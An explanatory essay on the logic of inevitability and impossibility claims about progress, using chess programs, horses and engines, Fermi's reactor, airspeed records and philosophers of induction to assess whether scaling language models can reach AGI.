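# Judging claims that past progress can never, or will certainly, reach a new kind of goal

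## The dispute and the terms it uses

Arguments from past progress infer what a line of work will achieve from what it has achieved so far. Engineers, investors and forecasters rely on them whenever a quantity such as speed, cost or accuracy has improved for some time and somebody wants to know where the improvement leads. Few people object when the next step is small. The quarrels begin when the goal is large and looks unlike anything on the record. Today the most prominent of them concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and whether systems that keep improving at particular tasks will end up matching human intelligence in general. Two opposite arguments recur:

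> Progress has been steady. Therefore it will reach the goal.

> The goal is different in kind. Therefore this progress cannot reach it.

An inevitability claim is the conclusion that a line of progress will certainly reach a stated goal, and an impossibility claim is the conclusion that it never can, however it continues. People who argue for inevitability start from a trend (a regular change in a measured quantity over time) and use extrapolation, inferring values outside the observed range by assuming that the pattern continues. Those who argue for impossibility start from the goal, which they believe differs from past achievements in kind, not only in amount.

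Each side often accuses the other of a category error, usually meaning that the other treats unlike things as alike. Philosophers use "category mistake" more strictly, for claims such as "the number two is blue". Whether the looser accusation is correct depends on the unstated assumptions in each argument.

### The first-step fallacy

The standard objection to the argument for inevitability comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. He came to believe that computers could translate well only if the material was simple or had been simplified. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) retells the general lesson he drew, which is that the step from failing at a task to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to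 doing it correctly. When people see a computer do badly something they thought it couldn't do at all, they tend to assume that it will do it well with time and some more engineering. The mistake, which Bar-Hillel called the fallacy of the first step, is to treat early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal.

In a talk in October 1967, Bar-Hillel illustrated the fallacy with chess. If a computer plays its first six or seven moves well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had told the same conference that a program by Richard Greenblatt now played like a talented person with at least two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT to play the program himself. It answered within a second, always with book moves, until Bar-Hillel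 deliberately played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then computed for about a minute and a half and made a blunder that effectively lost the game.

So nine good moves by the book had been poor evidence of how the program would play without the book. But hand-written programs of Greenblatt's general kind went on to beat the best human players. The AI publication Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that AlphaZero, a system from the Google laboratory DeepMind, later beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against. AlphaZero learned without any examples of chess games to copy. In 1967 Papert had put Greenblatt's success down to giving up the "old idea" of letting a computer learn from its mistakes. A fallacy is a defect in an argument, and the argument's conclusion can still be true. Bar-Hillel's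 point is that the first step does not guarantee the last, which is no reason to expect the last step to fail.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who had criticised AI research since 1965, returned to Bar-Hillel's point in 2012. Dreyfus argued that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting ultimate success, because first-step thinking already includes the idea of a successful last step. A person climbing a hill cannot be sure of reaching the sky by carrying on. In *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, White (2019) quotes a better-known image, that one might as well credit the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards flight to the moon, and refers readers to a 2007 paper by Dreyfus.

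The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone who hears it already knows roughly how tall trees are and how rockets work. The monkey does gain height, and getting to the moon requires height, but climbing can't take it there because trees end. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a goal that no one has yet reached by any route, and the two sides disagree about whether the current method will also stop short of its goal.

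Dreyfus also made a stronger claim in 2012, that there may have been no progress at all. He saw no reason to think that researchers were getting closer to AI, or that AI was even possible, and if it is impossible then talk of incremental progress towards it makes no sense. That conditional seems right, but it rules out progress only if AI is in fact impossible. Lacking a reason to think AI possible is not the same as having a reason to think it impossible, and until someone gives such a reason, the claim of zero progress remains hypothetical.

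### Horses and engines

Bar-Hillel himself moved from the cautious claim to a bolder one in the 1967 talk. He told a story about a teacher who tries to train circus lions to play chess, then to converse intelligently, and who disappears after a last night in their cage. The moral was that effort cannot make lions do what their innate abilities rule out, and that the same goes for computers. As far as anyone knew, only humans could converse intelligently. Yet Bar-Hillel added, by Forbes' account, that people did not know what makes conversation possible, and that if they did, they might be able to build a machine for it at considerable cost. His case against talking computers therefore rested on not knowing the mechanism, and he had identified no barrier to building one. People now ordinarily use AI systems by conversing with them.

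In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2020) argued for impossibility, saying he could see no more of a path from better machine learning to general AI than from better horse-breeding to the internal combustion engine. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Doctorow described it as statistical inference without a theory. A doorbell camera trained to match shapes to the label "face" will report a face in melting snow because it has no concept of a face. He argued that all the leading definitions of intelligence include comprehension, which statistical inference can approximate but will never lead to.

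Doctorow's second analogy is better than the one about the horse. People understood pistons and the expansion of gases long before the combustion engine. A very good blacksmith could have hammered out something close to a working piston after throwing away many failures, but the engine would have run haltingly. Making it reliable meant replacing hammering with casting and machining. Doctorow names the obstacle, which is the fine tolerances that controlled explosions require, and gives the reason hammering cannot meet them, so an engineer could check both.

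No comparably definite result supports the claim about machine learning. Whether a system that only learns to predict can come to represent what it predicts is an experimental question, and the results so far are mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 study in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found that the model represented the board internally and used this representation to play. In a more recent study, researchers trained models to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost without error, then found that the map implicit in the models was full of nonsensical routes.

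Doctorow's claim also changed from "I see no path" in July 2020 to "there is no path" that November, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Papert (1968) had already attacked this inference in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complaining that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. Papert was a partisan who had just oversold a chess program, but he was right on the logical point. Failing to imagine how something could be done is weak evidence that it can't be, and the evidence gets weaker the less the person knows about the available methods.

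### The missing premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume explained in the eighteenth century why a record of the past can never settle such questions alone. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two resemble each other. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because nature could change course tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, since anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is making the same assumption. Philosophers have never agreed on a solution to this problem, known as the problem of induction. The problem is no reason to stop extrapolating. Forecasts that a technology will stall rely on the assumption as much as forecasts that it will continue to improve, so neither side can use Hume against the other.

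What both sides need is a bridging premise, an extra assumption that connects the trend to a conclusion about the goal. With one added, the two arguments look like this:

> Progress has been steady. Whatever drives it will last until the measure reaches a certain level, and anything at that level has reached the goal. Therefore this progress will reach the goal.

> The goal is different in kind. This line of progress, however long it continues, cannot produce a thing of that kind. Therefore it cannot reach the goal.

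Both arguments are now valid, and the only remaining doubt is whether the middle sentence is true, which people can examine. Neither argument is a category mistake simply because of its form.

Someone who calls a goal "different in kind" still has to show that more of the same will not bring it about. Steam differs in kind from water, yet a stove produces it by adding heat at a steady rate. In a few cases a formal proof might show that more of the same will fail. Usually the support is an analogy, a theory about how the method works, or a record of failure, and arguing from a record of failure also means extrapolating a trend.

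Both bridging premises are also very strong, because they have to support very strong conclusions. The claim that progress will certainly reach the goal leaves no room for a ceiling or an interruption, and the claim that it cannot must hold for every way progress might continue, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Someone who says only that progress will probably reach the goal within twenty years, or probably will not, needs a much weaker premise.

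### The dispute over artificial intelligence

Most of the current argument is about large language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training afterwards. Scaling means improving these models by using more data, more computing power and more parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections inside the system. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare systems, and many of the trends that people extrapolate are rising benchmark scores. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Tech Brew (2025) describes it as a system that performs on par with humans or better at most tasks, but definitions vary, which affects nearly every survey on the subject.

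The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). There were 475 respondents, about two thirds of them in academia and a fifth students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is probably not 76% of all 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

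O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. Of 4,260 AI researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% said neither. The survey team did not define AGI and, as Tech Brew points out, did not ask about a date. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed the survey.

A majority was for "inevitable" and a larger majority for "scaling will not do it." A researcher can consistently hold both views by expecting AGI to arrive by some path other than scaling. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the samples differ. Both sets of answers are now more than a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field, and they are better evidence of how researchers' opinions are divided than of who is right.

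Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known defender of an impossibility claim about language models, and he supports it with a calculation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the latest version at the end of November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training on text alone can never bring AI to human-level intelligence", 2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text about a word long, at roughly three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet.

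The arithmetic is correct, but "never" does not follow from it. Children born blind receive nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up with human intelligence, though they do have touch, hearing and a body to move about in. LeCun's argument depends on a further premise, that text holds only a narrow and abstract slice of human knowledge and leaves out the intuitive grasp of physics, causes and space. That might be true, but it would count only against training on text alone, and developers now do more than that. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and adjusts when it fails.

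LeCun's broader argument is that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because acting in the world requires predicting the consequences of one's actions and language models cannot do this. He made this argument at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he grants the models are getting very good at writing code but holds that this will not lead to human-level intelligence at all. Further success at coding would therefore not change his mind much. He is not sceptical of machine intelligence in general, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to reach it with "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves from sights and sounds as well as words.

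Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two claims. He told Big Technology that known techniques had plenty of room left, but he suspected that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. More recently, Transformer reports, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, and said existing techniques might scale all the way "with some innovation". That amounts to roughly even odds on the bridging premise, which seems more useful to argue about than inevitability or impossibility. The estimate leaves open where "some innovation" ends and a "big idea" begins, so two people could watch the same system arrive and disagree about whether the old line of progress had reached the goal or a new one had replaced it.

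## Decide whether the claim is about meaning or about the world

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has reached the goal, because they are arguing about what the word for that goal means. If they expect the machine to do different things, they are arguing about the world, and one of them will turn out to be wrong. The phrase "category error" tends to make it hard to tell which argument people are having. For instance, the essay *Commodity Intelligence* attributes the appeal of "general intelligence" to "a costly category error".

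Taken strictly, the accusation of a category mistake is usually wrong for both inferences. "Steady progress will reach the goal" and "this progress can never reach it" are normally meaningful claims that could be true or false. They usually don't follow from the arguments given for them, because those arguments lack a premise connecting past progress to the new goal. There are exceptions, and recognizing them requires a clearer idea of what a category mistake is.

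### Category mistakes

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle seems to have been the first to use the label "category mistake", in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that a sentence can use ordinary words in good grammar and still be neither true nor false, because it joins expressions of types that don't go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* adapts one of his examples, "She came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears", from which nobody should conclude that she came home in two things. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* summarises another, the belief that a university is an entity in the same sense as its colleges, libraries and laboratories. Ryle was mainly arguing against the idea that the mind is a thing alongside the body.

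Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of a category mistake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor criticises the dictionary definition, which is roughly that a category mistake assigns a thing a quality that can properly belong only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", then "two is odd" would be a category mistake, but it is only false. If it means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" would be one too. Magidor therefore identifies category mistakes by comparing them with clear examples, such as "the number two is blue" or "the theory of relativity is eating breakfast".

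Comparing sentences in this way relies on how they sound, which can mislead. Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, and Magidor notes that using it for dates produces a category mistake, even though people do pick dates. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to those who know that some churches ordain women. Similarly, if "the machine understands" sounds absurd, that might be because of how we usually use the words or what we assume about machines, and neither shows what a machine could do.

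### The negation test

Magidor also describes a feature of category mistakes that gives a better test, which is that they stay odd when negated. "The number two isn't blue" is just as odd as "the number two is blue", whereas there is nothing odd about denying an ordinary falsehood such as "two plus two is five". One explanation is that "is blue" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and adding "not" doesn't remove that presupposition. In the same way, "George hasn't stopped smoking" still suggests that George used to smoke. The smoking example shows that a sentence can stay odd when negated without being a category mistake. But if a sentence's denial is perfectly in order, the sentence isn't a category mistake.

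The denial of "this progress will reach the goal" is "this progress will never reach the goal", which critics such as Doctorow and LeCun assert as a forecast and their readers understand as one. If the original claim were a category mistake, their denial would be one too, so a critic can't consistently call the claim nonsense and also predict that it will prove false. The impossibility claim passes the test as well, since its denial, "this progress might reach the goal after all", makes sense.

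A critic might reply that "never" in "it will never understand" rejects the word "understand", just as "not" in "Jill is not happy, she is elated" rejects the word "happy". The critic would then mean that "understand" is the wrong word for whatever the machine ends up doing. That may be a fair complaint about wording, but it is not a prediction about what the machine will be able to do.

Some philosophers also deny that category mistakes are meaningless. Arthur Prior and W. V. Quine were the best known of them in the 1950s and 1960s, and Quine dismissed the orthodox view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If category mistakes are false, then "the number two is blue" is false and "the number two isn't blue" is true. By the same reasoning, if "this system will understand" is a category mistake, then it is false and "this system will never understand" is true, so the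 critic seems able to say "never" after all.

But it is true only in the way that "the number two isn't blue" is true. It would be true however much progress there had been, even none, so the critic could no longer cite disappointing results in its support and would have to argue entirely from what "understand" means. Philosophers who take this view can say that "the number two isn't blue" sounds odd because it is too obvious to be worth asserting. "Language models will never reach human-level intelligence" isn't obvious, since researchers disagree about it and companies bet money on it. Anyone who offers it as news is therefore making a claim about the world, whichever theory of category mistakes is right.

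### What "different in kind" can mean

Calling a goal "different in kind" can mean at least three things: that it involves a property things of this sort cannot have, that it needs a different mechanism, or that it lies past a threshold on a scale where people are already making progress. Only the first is a claim about meaning.

#### A property that cannot apply

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the idea of a thinking machine might raise this kind of problem. In *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma quote a passage he wrote about it in the 1930s. If somebody had asked a century earlier whether a machine could liquefy a gas, the trouble would have been that nobody knew of a machine that could. But "a machine thinks", he wrote, seems somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

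Alan Turing, who had attended Wittgenstein's lectures, suspected that such reactions came from ordinary induction. People have seen thousands of machines, each good for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. If Turing was right, they are generalizing from a poor sample, even though their conclusion feels like a truth about the concept of a machine.

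Livengood and Sytsma asked members of the public whether a machine could think, and 17 of 65 (26%) said yes. In separate groups, 27 of 75 (36%) said a computer could, and 27 of 56 (48%) said a robot could. Almost everyone agreed that computers and robots are machines. The online survey was small, and it allowed only yes or no answers, so nobody could say that the question made no sense. Still, if a thinking machine were as plainly absurd as a coloured number, replacing "machine" with "robot" would probably not have nearly doubled the share who said yes.

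Even a real category difference may not put a goal out of reach. A town can create a university by founding colleges, libraries and laboratories and organising them together, although it would be a category mistake of Ryle's sort to expect that one of the colleges will eventually be the university. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, gives the physical example of temperature, which isn't defined for a single molecule but is defined for a large collection of them. Someone who argues that a property cannot apply to the parts still has to show that it cannot apply to anything they make up.

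#### Another mechanism

The Cyc project tried to build a general AI by having staff write experts' common-sense knowledge as rules. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis recalls that Cyc grew to 30 million entries, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The count doubled about every six years. On that trend it would pass 100 million in 2032, the point at which its builders hoped Cyc would know as much as a typical person.

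Cyc's builders expected that once the system knew enough, it would start to read and learn without help. Ruthenis thinks the project was doomed at any practical size because a general intelligence doesn't work by consulting rules, and he takes a similar view of language models. This disagreement is about the world, not the meaning of "know", so settling it requires finding out whether a system with as many rules as the builders thought necessary begins to learn.

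The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* makes a checkable claim of the same kind about language models. It lists what it considers missing, including hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and says language models have made no progress on any of them. That looks too strong, because *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds that current models generalise systematically within bounded domains, though it agrees that they lack persistent learning while in use. The evidence so far supports the post more on continual learning than on generalisation, so the dispute cannot be entirely about meaning.

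The need for another mechanism also doesn't mean a goal is far away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI and asks how much would have to change. LeCun is looking for a replacement that still uses deep learning (many-layered artificial neural networks), as language models do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Even if either is right that the current design can't reach AGI, much of the existing work could carry over to its successor.

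#### A threshold on the same scale

Some differences in kind come from differences in degree. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), called these superficial differences in kind. His example was ice, water and steam, which differ because their molecules move differently. Economos states Adler's definition exactly: two things share a graded property P, one has it above some critical value and the other below, and this explains why only one of them has a further property Q. "Superficial" is an unfortunate word, since the consequences can be enormous.

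A nuclear chain reaction shows how. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. Each splitting causes an average of *k* further splittings. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface, so *k* is low, and adding uranium raises it smoothly. If a reaction starts with 1,000 splittings and *k* is 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.01, the expected number is 1,000 × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21 million. A 2% difference in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. For a bare sphere of uranium-235, *k* reaches 1 at a mass of roughly 50 kilograms.

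Physicists can predict this threshold before they reach it. If they feed neutrons into a lump that is still too small, each one leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The inverse of the total, 1 − *k*, falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1, so they can plot it as they add material and estimate how much material will bring it to zero. Enrico Fermi's team used this method in Chicago in 1942 as they stacked the first reactor layer by layer. They were right to extrapolate to something no one had built, because they had a theory of what would happen when the line reached zero.

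Without such a theory, we can't tell from a rising curve whether there is a threshold or where it lies. When an AI ability is reported to have improved suddenly, we also need to know whether the system itself improved suddenly or the jump comes from how people score it.

Adler believed there were also radical differences in kind, which no underlying difference of degree explains, and that human conceptual thought was one. He admitted that he could find no secure example elsewhere in nature. In *The Question About Man* (reprinted 2011), he called the question of how humans differ from animals and machines a "mixed question". Philosophers can set out the possible answers and what would count as evidence for each, but choosing between them takes investigation. That seems the right way to treat most claims that a goal is different in kind.

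### When each conclusion follows

Each meaning of "different in kind" needs its own bridging premise.

| What "different in kind" means | "It cannot get there" follows if | "It will certainly get there" follows if |
|---|---|---|
| The property cannot apply to such a thing | Nothing that the work could build, or build up to, is of a type that can have the property | The work is certain to build up to something of another type that has the property |
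| The goal needs another mechanism | The goal requires the mechanism, and no continuation of the work can include it | Somebody is certain to add the mechanism, and the result is then sufficient |
| The goal lies past a threshold | Something is certain to stop the quantity short of the threshold | The quantity is certain to reach the threshold, and crossing it is sufficient |

People who argue that a mechanism is missing usually explain why the goal requires it but assume, without argument, that the field will not adopt it. Fields regularly adopt new methods, often without changing their names, as when developers of language models added reinforcement learning to text prediction. Before arguing about "this line of progress", the two sides need to agree on how much it can change and still count as the same line.

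People who argue for inevitability often show only that the quantity has been rising, and treating that rise as proof is the first-step fallacy again. Zvi avoids the fallacy when he insists that AI progress has been extremely fast but adds that this does not mean it will reach AGI.

### Goals that no performance could meet

Some goals seem out of reach because of how people define them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and that saying it does know the law is a further inference. If "real understanding" always means something more than behaving as if one understands, no exam result could demonstrate it.

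There is a good case for defining the goal this way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus stress in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few people would say the birds had a flexible grasp of what a person is. Salvaggio adds that developers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. The text's resemblance to human writing is therefore weak evidence of thought. A claim can also be meaningful even if nobody can test it from outside. For example, there is presumably a fact about whether an animal is in pain even when we can't tell from its behaviour.

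All this shows that passing a test may not be enough, but it doesn't show that nothing could be. A difference in process normally changes behaviour somewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves report that when people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often matched. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input flagged the uncertainty. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that answer a question perfectly and then struggle with the same question in different words. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), separates intelligence as a process from skill as its output, but proposes measuring the process by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

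Each of these gives "real understanding" some meaning that we can test with evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of a "conceptual error", but much of their own case consists of shortcomings like these, which AI systems may overcome. They played down AI's mathematical results as proofs of isolated and sometimes obscure problems, and that part of their case was out of date within months, after AI systems solved far more famous ones.

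People can also examine the process directly. Ruthenis imagines an enormous flowchart that lists what a general intelligence would do after every possible series of observations. With a computer powerful enough to run it, the flowchart would serve as an AGI for all practical purposes, but Ruthenis says it would not be one, because its internal structure is wrong. Researchers can investigate structure, as they did when they looked for a board inside the Othello model. Ruthenis also separates the definition from the forecast. Under this definition, a language model could drive humanity extinct without being an AGI, and in September 2025 Ruthenis gave roughly 20% to a group of outcomes in which language models scale far enough to transform or destroy the world.

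*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a machine may understand under one account of understanding but not under another. So it is reasonable to ask critics which account they are using and what a system would have to do, or contain, to satisfy it. Adler, for example, thought that human conceptual thought required something immaterial, but Economos reports that he accepted a test that could prove him wrong: a robot that conversed as plausibly as a person. Today's conversational systems put his claim in serious difficulty, though he deserves credit for making it testable. A critic who answers that nothing would satisfy their account may still be right about the inner life of machines, but is no longer predicting what machines will do. Such a critic also can't cite machines' failures as evidence, because they have already ruled out counting successes as evidence against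 their view.

### Cases said to be unlike any precedent

People can also protect a claim from any historical evidence by declaring that no past case applies. For example, someone told that earlier technologies took decades to change the economy might reply that AI is different, because enough intelligence would get round any obstacle. Someone on the other side might respond to a list of tasks that sceptics once thought beyond computers by saying that true intelligence is unlike all of those tasks.

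Sometimes, however, a case is unlike its precedents. No reactor had sustained a chain reaction before December 1942, but Fermi's team rightly gave that record little weight. Electricity and television did no mental work at all, so it would also be rash to conclude from their history that AI cannot take over most of it.

Fermi's team was entitled to set the record aside because they could say what was different about their pile and measure it as they built. If the inverse count had levelled off above zero, they would have learned before they finished that they were wrong. Someone who says that AI is different should likewise be able to name the difference, explain why it matters to the outcome and say what should happen along the way if the explanation is correct. Calling AI "unlike any precedent" only removes evidence, without giving any reason to expect success or failure. If it rules out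 the other side's comparisons, it also rules out the comparisons with the monkey in the tree and the horse-breeder.

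## Choose which trend to extend

The same history can support opposite forecasts, depending on which quantity a forecaster chooses to follow. Suppose somebody in 1840 had asked whether people would ever travel at 100 miles per hour. A forecaster with good records of horses' speeds would have said no, while one with good records of the fastest vehicles' speeds would have said yes.

### Horses, locomotives and aircraft

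A racehorse gallops at around 40 mph, and breeders have found that hard to improve. *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses* (Sharman and Wilson, 2023) analysed 692,534 times from British races between 1997 and 2014 and found that thoroughbreds were still getting faster, though slowly. Several studies had concluded that the horses had stopped improving. The paper's figures imply that sprinters gained about 0.015 yards per second each year, 60% of it through breeding. A century at that rate would add roughly 3 mph.

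Machines have a very different record. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected dated performance figures for a range of technologies and fitted each with a simple rule. Quality multiplies by a fixed factor *n* every thirty years, which is about the length of an engineer's inventive career:

> Q(t) = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

For the speed of land vehicles *n* came out at 1.86, so speed doubled about every 33 years. For aircraft it was 10.1, which means doubling every nine years. Some of the speeds in Lienhard's data are:

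| Year | Machine | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Trevithick's steam car | 17 |
| 1829 | The "Rocket" locomotive | 29 |
| 1839 | The "Lucifer" locomotive | 57 |
| 1903 | Siemens electric locomotive | 130.6 |
| 1905 | The Wright brothers' aeroplane | 39.5 |
| 1921 | Nieuport aeroplane | 210.6 |
| 1931 | Schneider Trophy seaplane | 407 |
| 1944 | Messerschmitt Me 262 jet | 585 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A jet | 2,070 |

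At the land rate, speed would grow from 57 mph in 1839 to 100 mph by about 1866. Locomotives reached 100 mph somewhat later than that, and no horse has ever reached it.

The top speed reached by any machine to date follows an envelope trend, which continues when one technology replaces another. It can differ greatly from the trend within a single technology. If a forecaster in 1903 had known the rate at which land speed records would rise and extended it from the Siemens locomotive, they would have predicted about 470 mph for 1965. A car reached 614 mph that year, so the forecast would have been decent for land vehicles, but it would have been too low by a factor of more than four for how fast people could travel.

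Doctorow, who compared machine learning to horse-breeding, and people who expect AI to keep advancing also differ in which trend they extend. Doctorow considers how far one method can go, while the others track the best result achieved by any method. Both may be right about the trend they chose.

### Why the airspeed record stopped

Envelope trends can stop too. The official airspeed record rose from 606 mph in November 1945 to 2,070 mph in May 1965. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, raised it to 2,193 mph on 28 July 1976, and no crewed jet has beaten that record in the fifty years since. Had airspeed kept multiplying by 10.1 every thirty years after 1965, it would have passed 200,000 mph by 2025, about eight times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

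Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the record as three or four generations of engine, each improving until it hit its limits and a better one took over. The last of them, the ramjet, supposedly reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h (2,175 mph), and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. The lack of incentive is a better explanation than the ramjet's limit, because an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, the Lockheed X-7, had already flown at 2,881 mph in the 1950s. *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) argues that even the Blackbird's airframe could go faster with new engines.

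Going faster was difficult and expensive, though. Davis recounts in *Airframe* that friction with the air made the Blackbird too hot for an ordinary aluminium frame, so Lockheed built it from titanium and had to design new tools for the job. The plane burned 5,000 gallons of special fuel an hour and needed its own fleet of tankers. The US government paid for this because it wanted photographs from an aircraft that nobody could shoot down. By the end of the 1980s, satellites had improved and an upgraded version of an older, slower spy plane cost less to run, so the Air Force ended the programme. Davis is explaining why the Blackbird retired, not why its record survived, but the same reasons would have discouraged anyone from paying for a faster successor.

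Lienhard had expected this in 1979, when the record was three years old. He doubted that much motivation remained to raise airspeeds, because starting, stopping and turning now determined a passenger's travel time.

The envelope also depends on which machines it includes. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and astronauts returning from the Moon in 1969 travelled at nearly 25,000 mph. A record restricted to jets would have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether people could reach the Moon.

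### Any data fit many patterns

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this problem of choice affects every inference from past cases. The course notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* give the example of a thousand observed emeralds, all green, from which it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and has been observed before now, or that is blue and has not been observed before now. The thousand emeralds are also all grue. By the same reasoning, all emeralds are grue, so the next one somebody digs up will be blue.

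The two inferences have the same form and use the same stones as evidence, but only one is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman concluded that learning from experience requires distinguishing properties that people can project onto new cases from properties that they can't.

The same thing happens with numbers. If a quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years, it may be doubling, in which case the next value is 8. Or the yearly increase may be growing by one, in which case the next value is 7. More generally, suppose a curve f(t) passes through every measurement, taken at times t₁ to tₙ. Then so does

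> f(t) + c × (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at each of those times. By choosing *c*, a forecaster can get any value whatever for next year.

Such curves look contrived, but they are sometimes correct. In 1965 the rule "airspeed grows tenfold every thirty years" fitted the past no better than "airspeed grows tenfold every thirty years until 1965 and then hardly at all". The second rule turned out to be nearly true, even though it sounds like something Goodman invented.

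Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. That might explain why nobody expects blue emeralds. It doesn't help with transport, because "the speed of a horse" and "the speed of the fastest vehicle" are both ordinary things to measure.

### Ask what produces the trend

The philosopher of science John Norton gives a more useful answer in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2022). He argues that no general rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones. Instead, some fact about the particular subject justifies each inference. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element are alike in this respect. The same inference from a few lumps of wax would be poor, because people use "wax" for many different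 mixtures. To find out how risky an inference is, one can therefore investigate the fact behind it.

For someone judging a claim about progress, this becomes a question: what produces this trend, and will it still operate at the goal?

Horse breeders select among differences that already exist between horses. Sharman and Wilson found that only about 12% of the variation in sprinting speed was heritable, and each generation takes years. This process could not produce a horse that gallops at 200 mph. Airspeeds rose because engineers developed new kinds of engine and governments were willing to pay for them, but governments later became unwilling to pay.

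In Lienhard's data, the share of a fuel's energy that steam engines turned into useful work rose 2.5-fold every thirty years between 1742 and 1850. If that trend had continued, engines would have been more than 100% efficient from about 1911, which is physically impossible. The data flatten after 1850. The trend existed because early engines wasted nearly all their heat and engineers kept finding ways to waste less, which can't continue once little avoidable waste is left.

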